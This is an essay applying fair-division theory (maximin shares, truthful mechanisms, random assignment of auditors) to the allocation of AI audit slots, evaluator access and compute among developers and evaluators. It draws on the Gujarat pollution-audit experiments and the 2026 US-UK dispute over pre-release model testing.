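They used the experiment to estimate a model that separates the effect of more inspections from the effect of less discretion. The regulator in the model has an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where inspections will reduce it most. Under this model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Yet the regulator's information was poor, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

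The threefold difference comes from the model, so it is less certain than the direct finding that random visits changed little. Still, it is a serious argument against equal shares. The case for targeting may be even stronger for AI audits if AI models differ more in danger than factories do in pollution. But the regulator knew these plants from earlier visits and could measure their emissions, whereas an evaluator often faces a new model whose most dangerous ability may be one that nobody has tested for. Guaranteeing a minimum also takes far fewer inspections when there are few developers, since one slot for each of five developers uses five, while one visit to each of 960 plants uses 960.

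### The case for a minimum

Uncertainty about risk is probably the best reason to give every developer something. In the six-slot example, suppose the evaluator has mixed up A and C, and C is actually the dangerous one. If it relies entirely on its estimates, it gives A four slots, B two and C none, and removes only 7.9 units instead of the 36 it expects. If it gives A three, B two and C one, it removes 23.75 instead of 35. Guaranteeing C a slot therefore removes one unit less when the estimates are right and almost 16 more when they are wrong, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is above about 6%. Giving each developer two slots would be better than this only if that chance were above 31%.

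If one audit is enough to show how dangerous a model is, the evaluator can do even better by testing each developer once before assigning the other three slots. This removes 21 units in the first round and 14 in the second, 35 in all, whichever developer turns out to be the dangerous one. But it requires teams that are still free after the first round and launches far enough away for the second round to be useful.

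Deterrence is another reason. *Audit Games* (2013), by Blocki and colleagues, studies a defender who can audit only one of several targets. The defender commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a punishment, and an adversary then decides where to break the rules. Punishment also harms the defender, for instance by creating a climate of fear, so the harshest possible punishment isn't necessarily the best choice.

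The same reasoning applies to three developers that might each skip a safety measure. Suppose skipping it gains a developer 1 if nobody checks and costs it 3 if an auditor does. With an audit probability of *p*, skipping doesn't pay if

3p ≥ 1 − p, or equivalently p ≥ 1/4.

An evaluator with one slot can deter all three developers by drawing lots, since each then faces a 1/3 chance of being audited. If it always audits the riskiest developer, the other two know they won't be audited and skip the measure. It can also combine the two approaches by giving the riskiest developer a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/4 chance.

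*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only some of the targets, which is closer to a set of specialist teams. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves open the cases where the number of agents is finite or the checks are noisy or partial, and evaluators of AI models face both complications.

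To deter developers, audits also need to carry a penalty and involve some surprise. Much of today's testing is voluntary, and auditors need the developer's help to get access, so the developer usually knows the date and could restore a missing safeguard before they arrive. A random audit would deter more if it covered records that the developer can't easily rewrite, or a model already on the market.

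A minimum would also protect the evaluator's reputation for impartiality. Discretion helped in Gujarat because the regulator used it to find polluters, but an official could also use it to spare a friend or harass a critic. If every developer gets one slot by rule, the evaluator can't exempt anyone and has to defend only how it assigns the remaining slots. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar minimum for the depth of audits, with a basic level of assurance for frontier AI generally and a higher level for the developers closest to the state of the art. The higher level would involve more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word.

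Small companies have the most to gain from an audit slot. A large developer that misses out still has its own testers, but a small one may get no other serious test of its model. A small company's model can also do harm. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and a model that far behind can still be dangerous if its safeguards are weak.

When there are fewer slots than developers, the minimum can only be a chance of a slot. With four slots and six developers, an evaluator could audit the two riskiest and draw lots among the other four for the remaining two slots, giving each of those four a 50% chance of an audit.

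## Will developers report their values truthfully?

An evaluator can divide audit slots only by the values developers report, so the 2/3 and 7/9 guarantees apply to shares calculated from those reports. A developer may get more by misreporting. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem with compute. A company has too few GPU servers for all its teams. One team could manage with slower machines but claims it can't, so it gets priority over a team that really can't. The manager can't check the claim, so the division looks fair according to the teams' reports.

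### How a false report pays

Suppose the evaluator divides four slots between developers A and B by divide-and-choose, using A's report to split the slots and B's report to choose a bundle.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A's false report | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B's true values | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both developers are honest, the bundles are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. B gets slots 1 and 4, and A gets the other two, which are worth 5 to it, equal to its maximin share. If A sends the false report instead, the most even split puts slot 1 in one bundle and the other three slots in the other. B gets slot 1, and A gets the other three, which are really worth 6 to it. B's value drops from 8 to 7, but its maximin share is only 3, so the evaluator would see nothing unfair in the result.

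The lie works only because A has guessed B's values correctly. If B had preferred the three slots, A would have been left with slot 1, worth 4, less than its share. In *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) note that a divider who knows the other side's values can find the most beneficial lie by solving a standard packing problem. AI developers may know enough about each other's launch plans to guess each other's values reasonably well.

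### Safe reports and truthful procedures

In this example, if A reports honestly, it gets at least 5 whatever B reports. Any procedure with a maximin share guarantee protects honest developers in the same way, because the guarantee holds for every possible set of reports. An honest developer gets the promised fraction of its true maximin share even if all the others lie. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) therefore call honesty a *safe* strategy in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*.

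A lie might still raise the minimum that a developer can be sure of. *Fair Shares* (2022), by Babaioff and Feige, proves that this problem is avoidable in principle. Any share that an evaluator can always provide can be replaced by one that guarantees every developer at least as much, and under which lying never raises the minimum a developer can be sure of. However, finding the replacement may take too much computation.

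Safety may satisfy a cautious developer, but one that wants as much as possible could still lie. A procedure is *truthful* if honesty is also the most profitable choice, whatever the others report. If the procedure uses a lottery, the usual requirement is that it be *truthful in expectation*:

E[vᵢ(Xᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[vᵢ(Xᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ))].

Here vᵢ is developer *i*'s true valuation, vᵢ′ is any other report it could make, v₋ᵢ is the others' reports, and Xᵢ is the bundle it receives. The averages are over the procedure's lottery, and the inequality must hold for every combination of the others' reports, so a developer has no reason to guess what they will be. The definition assumes that developers care only about averages, and so are indifferent between a guaranteed value of 5 and an even chance of 4 or 6. This may not be true of a company with one launch a year.

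Truthfulness is easy to achieve by itself. An evaluator could ignore the reports and give every slot to a randomly chosen developer. It is much harder to also guarantee every developer a reasonable fraction of its maximin share in every outcome of the lottery.

### The price of truthfulness

Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, prove limits on how large that fraction can be without payments. The best possible fraction is exactly 2/3 for two developers, at most 6/7 for three, and at most 9/10 for four or more. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra obtained these results by adapting constructions that Lin, Tao, Wu and Zhang had made for chores. Babaioff and Frosh checked the proofs.

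The argument for two developers uses only four slots and three valuations. Suppose an evaluator promises each developer at least 70% of its maximin share in every outcome. Each share below is 3, so each developer must receive a value of at least 2.1.

| Valuation | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | What meets the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Slot 1, or the other three together |
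| Y | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Slot 2, or the other three together |
| Z | 2.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Two or more slots, including slot 1 or 2 |

First suppose that A reports Y and B reports X. A must get slot 2, because otherwise it would need all the other slots, leaving B with only slot 2, which is worth 1 to B. B must get slot 1 for the same reason. Slots 3 and 4 are worth 1 each to both developers, so if the reports are honest, their values add up to at most 8.

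Now suppose A's true valuation is Y but it reports Z. B must still get slot 1, since otherwise it would need the other three, leaving A with just one slot. A therefore gets slot 2 and at least one of slots 3 and 4, a bundle whose true value to A is at least 4. For honesty to be at least as good for A, it must expect at least 4 from reporting Y. B could also report Z, so B must also expect at least 4 from honesty. Since the total is at most 8, each expects exactly 4 when both are honest.

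This restricts what the evaluator can give a developer that reports Z when the other reports X. If that developer had any chance of getting slots 2, 3 and 4, a developer with valuation Y would expect more than 4 from reporting Z. So the developer reporting Z always gets slot 2 and exactly one of slots 3 and 4, which is worth 3 to it if Z is its true valuation.

Finally, suppose both developers report X. One gets slot 1 and the other gets the remaining three slots, so at least one developer has a 50% chance or better of getting the three. If that developer's true valuation is Z, it values the three slots at 4 and slot 1 at 2.05, so its expected value is at least 3.025. Reporting Z honestly would have given it only 3, so it gains by lying and the procedure isn't truthful. The same argument works with A and B exchanged.

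The same contradiction appears for any guarantee above 2/3, provided slot 1's value under Z is close enough to 2. The argument no longer works at exactly 2/3, because one slot worth 2 would satisfy a developer with valuation Z.

The 2/3 in the older theorem is a minimum for any number of honest developers, and later proofs have raised it. Babaioff and Frosh's 2/3 is the most that any procedure can guarantee two developers when their honesty isn't assured. If it were, both could have their full shares, so incentives alone cause the loss.

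Babaioff and colleagues had already found a truthful procedure that achieves 2/3 for two developers. If the developers name different favourite slots, each gets its favourite, and the evaluator splits the rest into two bundles and tosses a coin to decide who gets which. If they name the same favourite, the evaluator splits all the slots into two bundles, each worth at least 2/3 of a maximin share to both developers, and assigns them by coin toss.

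With their true values from the divide-and-choose example, A and B both name slot 1, so the bundles are {1} and {2, 3, 4}. A gets 4 or 6, an average of 5. If A named slot 2 instead, it would get slot 2 for certain and, on average, half the value of slots 3 and 4, for a total of 4.5. Naming a false favourite always lowers a developer's average value by half the difference between its true favourite and the slot it names.

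For larger groups, Babaioff and Frosh use a case in which all developers have the same values and the slots' total value averages slightly less than 10 per developer. At least one developer must expect less than 10, but it could report certain false values that would force the evaluator to give it slots truly worth 10 or more. The case has only five more slots than developers, so the evaluator could always give every developer its full share if all of them reported honestly.

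They also calculate how much a procedure must reward lying if it guarantees more than these limits. If a procedure guarantees two developers their full shares, a developer can in some cases get at least 4% more by lying than by being honest. For five developers, the corresponding figure is 2%. These are minimums, and the gain can be larger, as when A gained 20% by lying under divide-and-choose.

### Why truthful procedures need a lottery

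Without a lottery, truthful procedures can guarantee far less. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, prove that a truthful procedure that divides all *m* slots between two developers without a lottery can't guarantee each more than 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ of its maximin share, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 1/2 for four slots, 1/6 for twelve and 1/20 for forty.

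The reason is that under any such procedure, for each slot, some developer can always secure it by sending the right report. Suppose one developer can secure two slots, and the other values those two far above all the rest. The first can take both and leave the other with almost nothing it values. To avoid this, the evaluator essentially has to let one developer take a single favourite slot and give the other everything else. With twelve equally useful slots, the first developer gets one slot, although its maximin share is six.

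Choosing at random between procedures of this kind doesn't help, because each outcome is as unfair as before. The lottery has to be truthful only on average. Ma and colleagues design such a lottery for any number of developers and guarantee each a sixth of its share. Every developer names its *n* − 1 favourite slots, where *n* is the number of developers, and its chance of getting a particular slot is

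1/n + 1/n (if it named the slot) − k / (n(n − 1)),

where *k* is the number of other developers that named the slot. With three developers, each starts with a 1/3 chance of every slot, gains another 1/3 for a slot it names, and loses 1/6 for each competitor that names it. A developer's own list determines only which slots get the bonus, so it does best by naming its real favourites.

The difficult part is turning these chances into complete divisions that all meet the guarantee. Ma and colleagues reserve very valuable slots through a random matching and give developers that miss out several less valuable ones instead. The reported numbers affect how slots are combined in each outcome, but not a developer's chance of getting any one slot. A developer that cares only about its average result therefore neither gains nor loses by lying about the numbers.

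The best truthful guarantee known for very large groups is 1/6, but better ones exist for a realistic number of AI developers. For *n* developers, an earlier procedure by Babaioff and colleagues guarantees 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2), where Hₙ₋₁ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1). This is higher than 1/6 for up to 31 developers. For three developers, an earlier guarantee of 1/*n*, which Ma and colleagues credit to Bu and Tao, is higher still.

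| Developers | Best truthful guarantee known | Limit for any truthful procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| 5 | about 0.24 | 9/10 |
| 15 | about 0.19 | 9/10 |
| 32 or more | 1/6, about 0.17 | 9/10 |

The gaps between the two columns are large, so better procedures may exist. In the twelve-slot example with three developers, a third of C's share is 3.3, so C could be sure of only two slots, rather than the four in its full share. Under any procedure in the table, each developer would still get at least its proportional share on average, but an evaluator that divides its calendar once a year would make only one draw each time.

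### What developers have to reveal

Developers may be reluctant to put a number on every slot, since doing so could reveal a launch date or a risk that worries them. An evaluator could instead ask each developer to choose between two bundles, or just to rank the slots. If developers answer honestly, the guarantees for groups of realistic size are as follows.

| What each developer reports | Five developers | Fifteen developers |
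|---|---|---|
| A value for every slot | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| Preferences between pairs of bundles | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A ranking of the slots | between 0.24 and 0.44 | between 0.19 and 0.30 |

Lin and colleagues cite an earlier result that comparisons of bundles are enough for the 1/2 guarantee. They prove that comparisons are also enough to come arbitrarily close to full shares, but only for the enormous groups that their main theorem requires. None of these procedures is claimed to be truthful.

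Rankings allow only a much weaker guarantee because they omit how much better one slot is than the next. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis prove that no procedure based on rankings can guarantee each developer more than 1/Hₙ of its maximin share, even if everyone is honest. For three developers, the limit is 1/2.

Their proof for three developers uses six slots that all three rank in the same order. Each developer must get one of the top three slots, because those might be the only ones it values. Suppose the evaluator promises more than half a share:

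- The developer with slot 1 might value all six slots equally. Its share would then be two slots, so it needs two.
- The developer whose best slot is slot 2 might value slot 1 highly and the other five equally at a low value. Its share would be two of those five, so it also needs two.
- The developer whose best slot is slot 3 might value slots 1 and 2 highly and the other four equally at a low value. Its share would be all four, so it needs three.

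They need seven slots between them, but there are only six.

Babaioff and colleagues show that an evaluator could guarantee each developer a quarter of its maximin share if it also knew how many of the developer's top *n* slots are worth less than that quarter on their own. For fifteen developers, knowing this number raises the truthful guarantee from 0.19 to 0.25 of a share. But the evaluator must know it independently, because developers could gain by misreporting it.

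### Could a regulator set the values?

A regulator that already knew how each developer ranks the slots would have less need to trust the developers. Taking turns isn't normally truthful, because a developer can take a contested slot first and leave its favourite for later if nobody else wants it. If the regulator picks for the developers using rankings it already knows, they have nothing to misreport. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis show that repeating the order A, B, B guarantees two developers 2/3 of their maximin shares without a lottery. For *n* developers, a similar sequence guarantees 2/(*n* + 1), which is 1/3 for five developers. Knowing the rankings doesn't completely remove the incentive to misreport if developers must still report their values. Babaioff and Frosh's 9/10 limit holds even when all developers share a publicly known ranking.

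The regulator could go further and assign every value itself, perhaps from launch dates and the risks each team tests. Since developers would report nothing, it could use the 7/9 procedure, but the guarantee would then apply to the regulator's estimates. Suppose each slot's true value to a developer is between 80% and 125% of the estimate. The bundle may be worth 20% less than the regulator thinks, and the estimated share may be 20% too low, so the developer is sure of

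0.8 × 0.8 × 7/9, or about 0.50

of its true share. This is twice the best truthful guarantee for five developers. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to about 1.8 in either direction before the regulator would do better with the truthful procedure.

However, some errors are much larger. If a launch has slipped without the regulator's knowledge, the regulator may assign a high value to a slot that is now worthless to the developer, and then the developer isn't guaranteed any positive fraction of its maximin share. The regulator would also get much of its information from the developers, who could mislead it about their launch dates instead of their values, although a false date is easier to discover later.

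### Who should choose the auditor?

Honest reports can also cause problems, because a developer might prefer a lenient team to a strict one. A procedure that respected this preference would send lenient teams to the developers that most wanted them.

Current proposals leave developers much choice over who audits them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify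 them. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. But competition for clients can also reward leniency. The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body for accreditation and funding. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. This describes most private evaluations, but "entirely" is too strong because the British institute chose some systems itself.

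There is good experimental evidence on this conflict of interest from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economists who ran the inspection experiment also tested a reform of private pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants over two years. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that 240 plants kept this system, while 233 plants chosen at random switched to a new one with four changes:

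- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, although a full audit cost about 40,000.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

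Gujarat's old audit system already had safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. This suggests that licensing verifiers won't be enough if developers still choose and pay them. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

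The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors, though J-PAL thinks adapted versions would probably have similar effects. AI audits would be harder to check than pollution readings. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place a few weeks later, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests and look for results the first had left out. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and conflicts of interest or a lack of expertise might leave only one or two teams eligible for a given audit.

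An evaluator or regulator could combine random assignment with a fair division of dates. Developers would report how much they value each week, and after the weeks were divided, a lottery would assign a qualified team to each week. Developers could still misreport how much they value the weeks, but they could no longer use their reports to get a lenient team. Each developer would have to report a week's average value across the teams it might draw, so the 7/9 guarantee would apply to that average and not to the week's value with the team it got.

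## Evaluation access and compute: are they indivisible?

Budish proposed the maximin share for indivisible goods, such as seats in a course. Audit slots are also indivisible, but evaluation access and compute may not be. When several parties can share a resource, two-thirds of a maximin share may be far less than each of them could have. The agents also differ, since the parties with claims to access and compute are mostly evaluators rather than developers.

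### Access that everyone can have

Suppose a developer can offer access to its finished model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's written-out reasoning, and each of three evaluators values these at 5, 3 and 2 respectively. If only one evaluator could have each kind of access, every maximin share would be 2. But giving access to one evaluator doesn't prevent the developer from giving it to the others, so all three could have everything, worth 10 to each. A developer that gave each evaluator just one kind of access would meet the maximin standard in full, but the evaluators would get a total value of 10 instead of the possible 30.

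Developers have reason to admit only a few evaluators, because each one added is a possible source of leaks. Choosing them means deciding whom to trust, and a rule for dividing scarce items doesn't help with that.

Access becomes scarce again when evaluators share limited capacity, like the testers who told Axios they soon hit the usage cap on a shared endpoint. Suppose such an endpoint can answer 600,000 queries before launch and four evaluators want as many as they can get. If the developer sets no individual limits, an evaluator that starts its automated tests first could use most of the queries. A quota of 150,000 each prevents this. A single query is such a small part of the quota that indivisibility doesn't matter.

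### The American request to go first

In September 2026 the American and British governments began competing for access to the same models. Politico broke the story on 24 September. The White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, the British testing institute, until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

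The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. This fits the executive order of June 2026, under which only the US government gets an early preview, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

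The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day and said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

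The two governments could have used the same model at the same time, so only some parts of access were in dispute, including the order of testing. Only one agency can go first, so if first place is the item to divide, every agency's maximin share is zero. The standard would then be met even if the Americans went first every time. That could happen often, because the US government has testing agreements with several developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

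Two agencies can test a model at the same time before its release unless someone requires them to take turns. Suppose a model is ready 30 days before launch, and each day of testing is worth the same to both agencies. If they test in parallel, each gets 30 days. If only one may test at a time, each agency's maximin share is 15 days. The American agency could take the first 20 days and leave the British agency, AISI, with 10, which is exactly two-thirds of its maximin share. So a rule against parallel testing can deprive AISI of 20 of its 30 possible days and still meet the two-thirds guarantee.

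The American argument doesn't depend on scarcity. If the aim is to repair US systems before anyone else has the model, British access during that period harms the US government even if the Americans' own testing time is unchanged. The guarantee can fail when one party's access harms another in this way. A fair timetable wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two governments disagree about whether they should have access at the same time.

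If five evaluators compete for three permanent desks at a developer's offices, every maximin share is zero. But three desks over ten weeks provide 30 desk-weeks, so each evaluator could have six. This works only if six weeks at a desk are useful, which they would not be to an evaluator that needed all ten to learn the company's systems.

### Compute in small units

Compute is much easier to divide. Suppose values are additive and no unit is worth more than ε to an agent. The agent can put the units one at a time into whichever of *n* bundles is worth least to her so far. No two bundles then ever differ by more than ε, so the worst bundle is close to the average:

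proportional share − ε(n − 1)/n ≤ MMS ≤ proportional share.

The maximin share is therefore always within one unit of the proportional share. For example, if seven evaluators share 10,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one hour on one AI chip), the proportional share is about 1,428.6 chip-hours and the maximin share is 1,428.

Two-thirds of a full 1,428-hour share is 952 hours. A funder could therefore meet the two-thirds guarantee by giving six evaluators 952 hours each and the seventh 4,288. Even under the 7/9 guarantee, six evaluators could get 1,111 hours each and the seventh 3,334. Yet the funder could give all seven their full shares and have four hours left over.

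Evaluators can also do well if they value units differently, perhaps because some hours fall closer to a launch. Taking turns produces a division that is envy-free up to one item. Liu and colleagues report that every such division also brings each agent within one item of her proportional share. Each agent therefore gets at least

1 − ε / (proportional share)

of her maximin share. If no unit is worth more than 1% of an evaluator's proportional share, it gets at least 99% of its maximin share. Turn-taking does at least as well as the 7/9 guarantee whenever the most valuable unit is worth no more than 2/9 of a proportional share, so the more elaborate procedure is useful mainly for large items.

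When compute is uniform, an equal division gives every evaluator its full maximin share, provided each cares only about how much it gets and more is never worse. Any split into *n* bundles leaves at least one with 1/*n* of the total or less, so an evaluator's maximin share is the value of exactly 1/*n* of the total. Values don't have to be additive, so the first hundred hours can be worth far more than the next hundred.

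### Jobs that need a minimum cluster

An equal division also meets the standard when it is useless. Suppose five evaluators share 1,000 chips, and each has a job that needs at least 256 chips working together. An equal division gives each evaluator 200 chips, which is too few to run the job. Each evaluator's maximin share is zero, so this division meets the standard, even though the same chips could run three of the five jobs at once.

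The funder could draw lots for three clusters of 256 chips, which would give each evaluator a 60% chance. If the jobs can be paused, it is better to divide the time as well. Over ten days, three clusters provide 30 cluster-days, or six for each evaluator:

| Cluster | First user | Second user | Third user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, days 1–6 | B, days 7–10 | |
| 2 | B, days 1–2 | C, days 3–8 | D, days 9–10 |
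| 3 | D, days 1–4 | E, days 5–10 | |

Each evaluator gets six days and never needs two clusters at once, but B and D must pause their jobs and resume them on another cluster. If a job had to run for six days without a break, each cluster could complete only one in ten days, and two evaluators would get nothing. Five-day jobs would all fit, because the clusters could complete six of them. So the minimum running time can matter as much as the minimum size.

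A minimum useful amount also causes problems for standards based on envy. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, two evaluators divide one desk worth 10 and 100 chips. At least 51 chips are worth 11, and any smaller number is worth 0.5. Suppose A gets the desk and 49 chips, worth 10.5 in total, and B gets 51 chips, worth 11. Both receive their full maximin shares, but A envies B.

*Envy-freeness for mixed goods* is a standard for dividing divisible and indivisible resources together. It allows one party to envy another's bundle only if that bundle has no useful divisible part and removing one item from it would end the envy. No division in this example meets that standard. Whoever lacks the desk either has all 51 chips and is envied, or has fewer and envies the other, who has the desk and the remaining chips.

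### Desks and chips together

A developer might give evaluators both desks, which must stay whole, and compute, which it can split. In *Maximin Fairness with Mixed Divisible and Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2020) prove that adding divisible resources doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee. Each evaluator first marks where she would cut the divisible resource to make her best set of bundles, one per evaluator. Five evaluators make at most 20 cuts, leaving at most 21 pieces, which the procedure then treats as indivisible items. Every evaluator can still make her best bundles from the pieces and the desks, so no maximin share changes, and the later 7/9 guarantee applies.

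Bei and colleagues also prove that adding a little divisible compute can make a particular case harder. The earlier nine-slot case illustrates this. The three developers can't all get their full shares, but they can if slot 1, which is worth 1 to each of them, is removed.

Replacing slot 1 with a small amount of compute, also worth 1 to each developer, returns every maximin share to 40. The slot values are all whole numbers, so the compute can bring everyone up to 40 only if a single developer is short, by exactly 1. But then giving that developer slot 1 in the original case would have given everyone a full share, which is impossible.

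With more compute, the guarantee improves. If *D* is all the divisible resources together, Bei and colleagues' procedure guarantees a fraction of

min{ 1, 1/2 + min over agents *i* of vᵢ(D) / (2(n − 1) · MMSᵢ) }.

For five evaluators, the guarantee is 3/4 of a maximin share if the compute is worth two maximin shares to each of them, and a full share if it is worth four. The guarantee exceeds 7/9 of a share once the compute is worth more than about 2.2 shares.

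Liu and colleagues describe another standard that becomes stricter as more of the value is divisible. Suppose one of five evaluators values the divisible compute at 80 and the indivisible desks at 20. Its proportional share is a fifth of the total, or 20. Since desks make up a fifth of the total value, the evaluator may fall short of that share by at most a fifth of the value of a desk it didn't get. If that desk is worth 10, the evaluator gets at least 18. A division that meets this standard always exists, and a computer can find one efficiently.

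### When evaluators disagree about what they can split

Whether a server is divisible can depend on the evaluator. An evaluator running thousands of short tests could use any fraction of the server, while one running a single job that fills the server's memory needs all of it. Bei, Ding and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Approximate Maximin Share with Subjective Divisibility*. In their model, an agent who regards an item as indivisible gets no value from part of it, while an agent who regards it as divisible gets value in proportion to the part she receives.

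Their smallest example has two agents and three items, which could be servers, each worth 1:

| Evaluator | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needs all of it | needs all of it | can use part | 1.5 |
| B | needs all of it | can use part | needs all of it | 1.5 |

A would pair each of the first two servers with half of server 3, and B would pair servers 1 and 3 with halves of server 2. But if the developer splits server 3, B can't use either half, and if it splits server 2, A can't. Every division leaves at least one of them with a value of at most 1, which is two-thirds of a share. No procedure can guarantee more than this for any number of agents.

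In June 2026, Bei and colleagues raised the general guarantee from 1/2 to 5/9 and gave efficient procedures that achieve 2/3 for up to four agents. For five or more agents, the best possible fraction is between 5/9 and 2/3.

The usual proof fails because giving one agent a single item can lower the others' shares. Suppose three evaluators want one large server, and one of them, A, could use any third of it. If another evaluator takes the whole server, A's share falls from a third of the server's value to nothing. The new procedure first assigns items worth at least 5/9 of a share to someone, giving out only the necessary part if the recipient can use it. It then splits medium-sized items between pairs of agents who can each use half. Bag filling with whole items completes most of the remaining bundles, but agents with many medium-sized items need separate treatment.

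The disagreement matters much less when there are many equal servers. If there are enough to give every evaluator *a* whole servers but not *a* + 1, where *a* is at least 2, each gets at least *a*/(*a* + 1) of its maximin share. With 23 servers and five evaluators, each gets four, which is at least 80% of its share, and three servers are left over. For an evaluator that could use part of any server, the maximin share is 4.6 servers, so four is about 87% of it.

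### Chips and queries at once

Evaluators usually need several resources together, since chips are of little use without permission to query the model. When such resources come in indivisible weeks and teams, it may be impossible to guarantee every evaluator any positive fraction of its maximin share. This problem doesn't arise if the resources are divisible and each evaluator needs them in fixed proportions.

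*Dominant resource fairness*, a rule that Ghodsi and colleagues devised for shared computers, works as follows. An agent's dominant resource is the one of which she needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule gives all agents the same fraction of their dominant resources, together with the right amounts of everything else, and makes that fraction as large as supplies allow. Let dᵢᵣ be the amount of resource *r* that agent *i* needs for each unit of her dominant resource, with both measured as fractions of total supply. The common fraction is

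x = 1 / (max over resources *r* of the sum of dᵢᵣ over all agents).

Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, give an example with three agents and two resources. Here the resources are chips and queries:

| Evaluator | What it needs | Chips received | Queries received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% of queries for every 10% of chips | 5/11 | 2/11 |
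| B | 2% of queries for every 10% of chips | 5/11 | 1/11 |
| C | 2% of chips for every 10% of queries | 1/11 | 5/11 |

The needs for chips add up to 1 + 1 + 1/5 = 11/5 and the needs for queries to 8/5. Chips therefore run out first, and *x* is 5/11. An equal division would give each evaluator a third of both resources. The rule gives each evaluator about 36% more of its dominant resource.

The rule also gives each evaluator more than its maximin share. In any division of the resources into *n* bundles, at least one bundle contains no more than 1/*n* of the evaluator's dominant resource, so the evaluator's maximin share is what it can do with an equal division. Lou and Luo list a guarantee of at least that much among the rule's four standard properties. The others are that no agent envies another, that no change could help one agent without hurting another, and that no agent can gain by misreporting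 its needs. Unlike the truthful procedures for indivisible slots, this rule provides a full maximin share to any number of agents, and it needs no lottery.

Truthfulness means an evaluator can't gain by misreporting its needs, but it could still gain by registering more than once. If C registered as two separate evaluators, the common fraction would fall to 1/2.6, or about 0.38, but C would receive it twice and get 0.77 of the queries instead of 0.45. A developer would therefore have to decide which organisations count as separate claimants.

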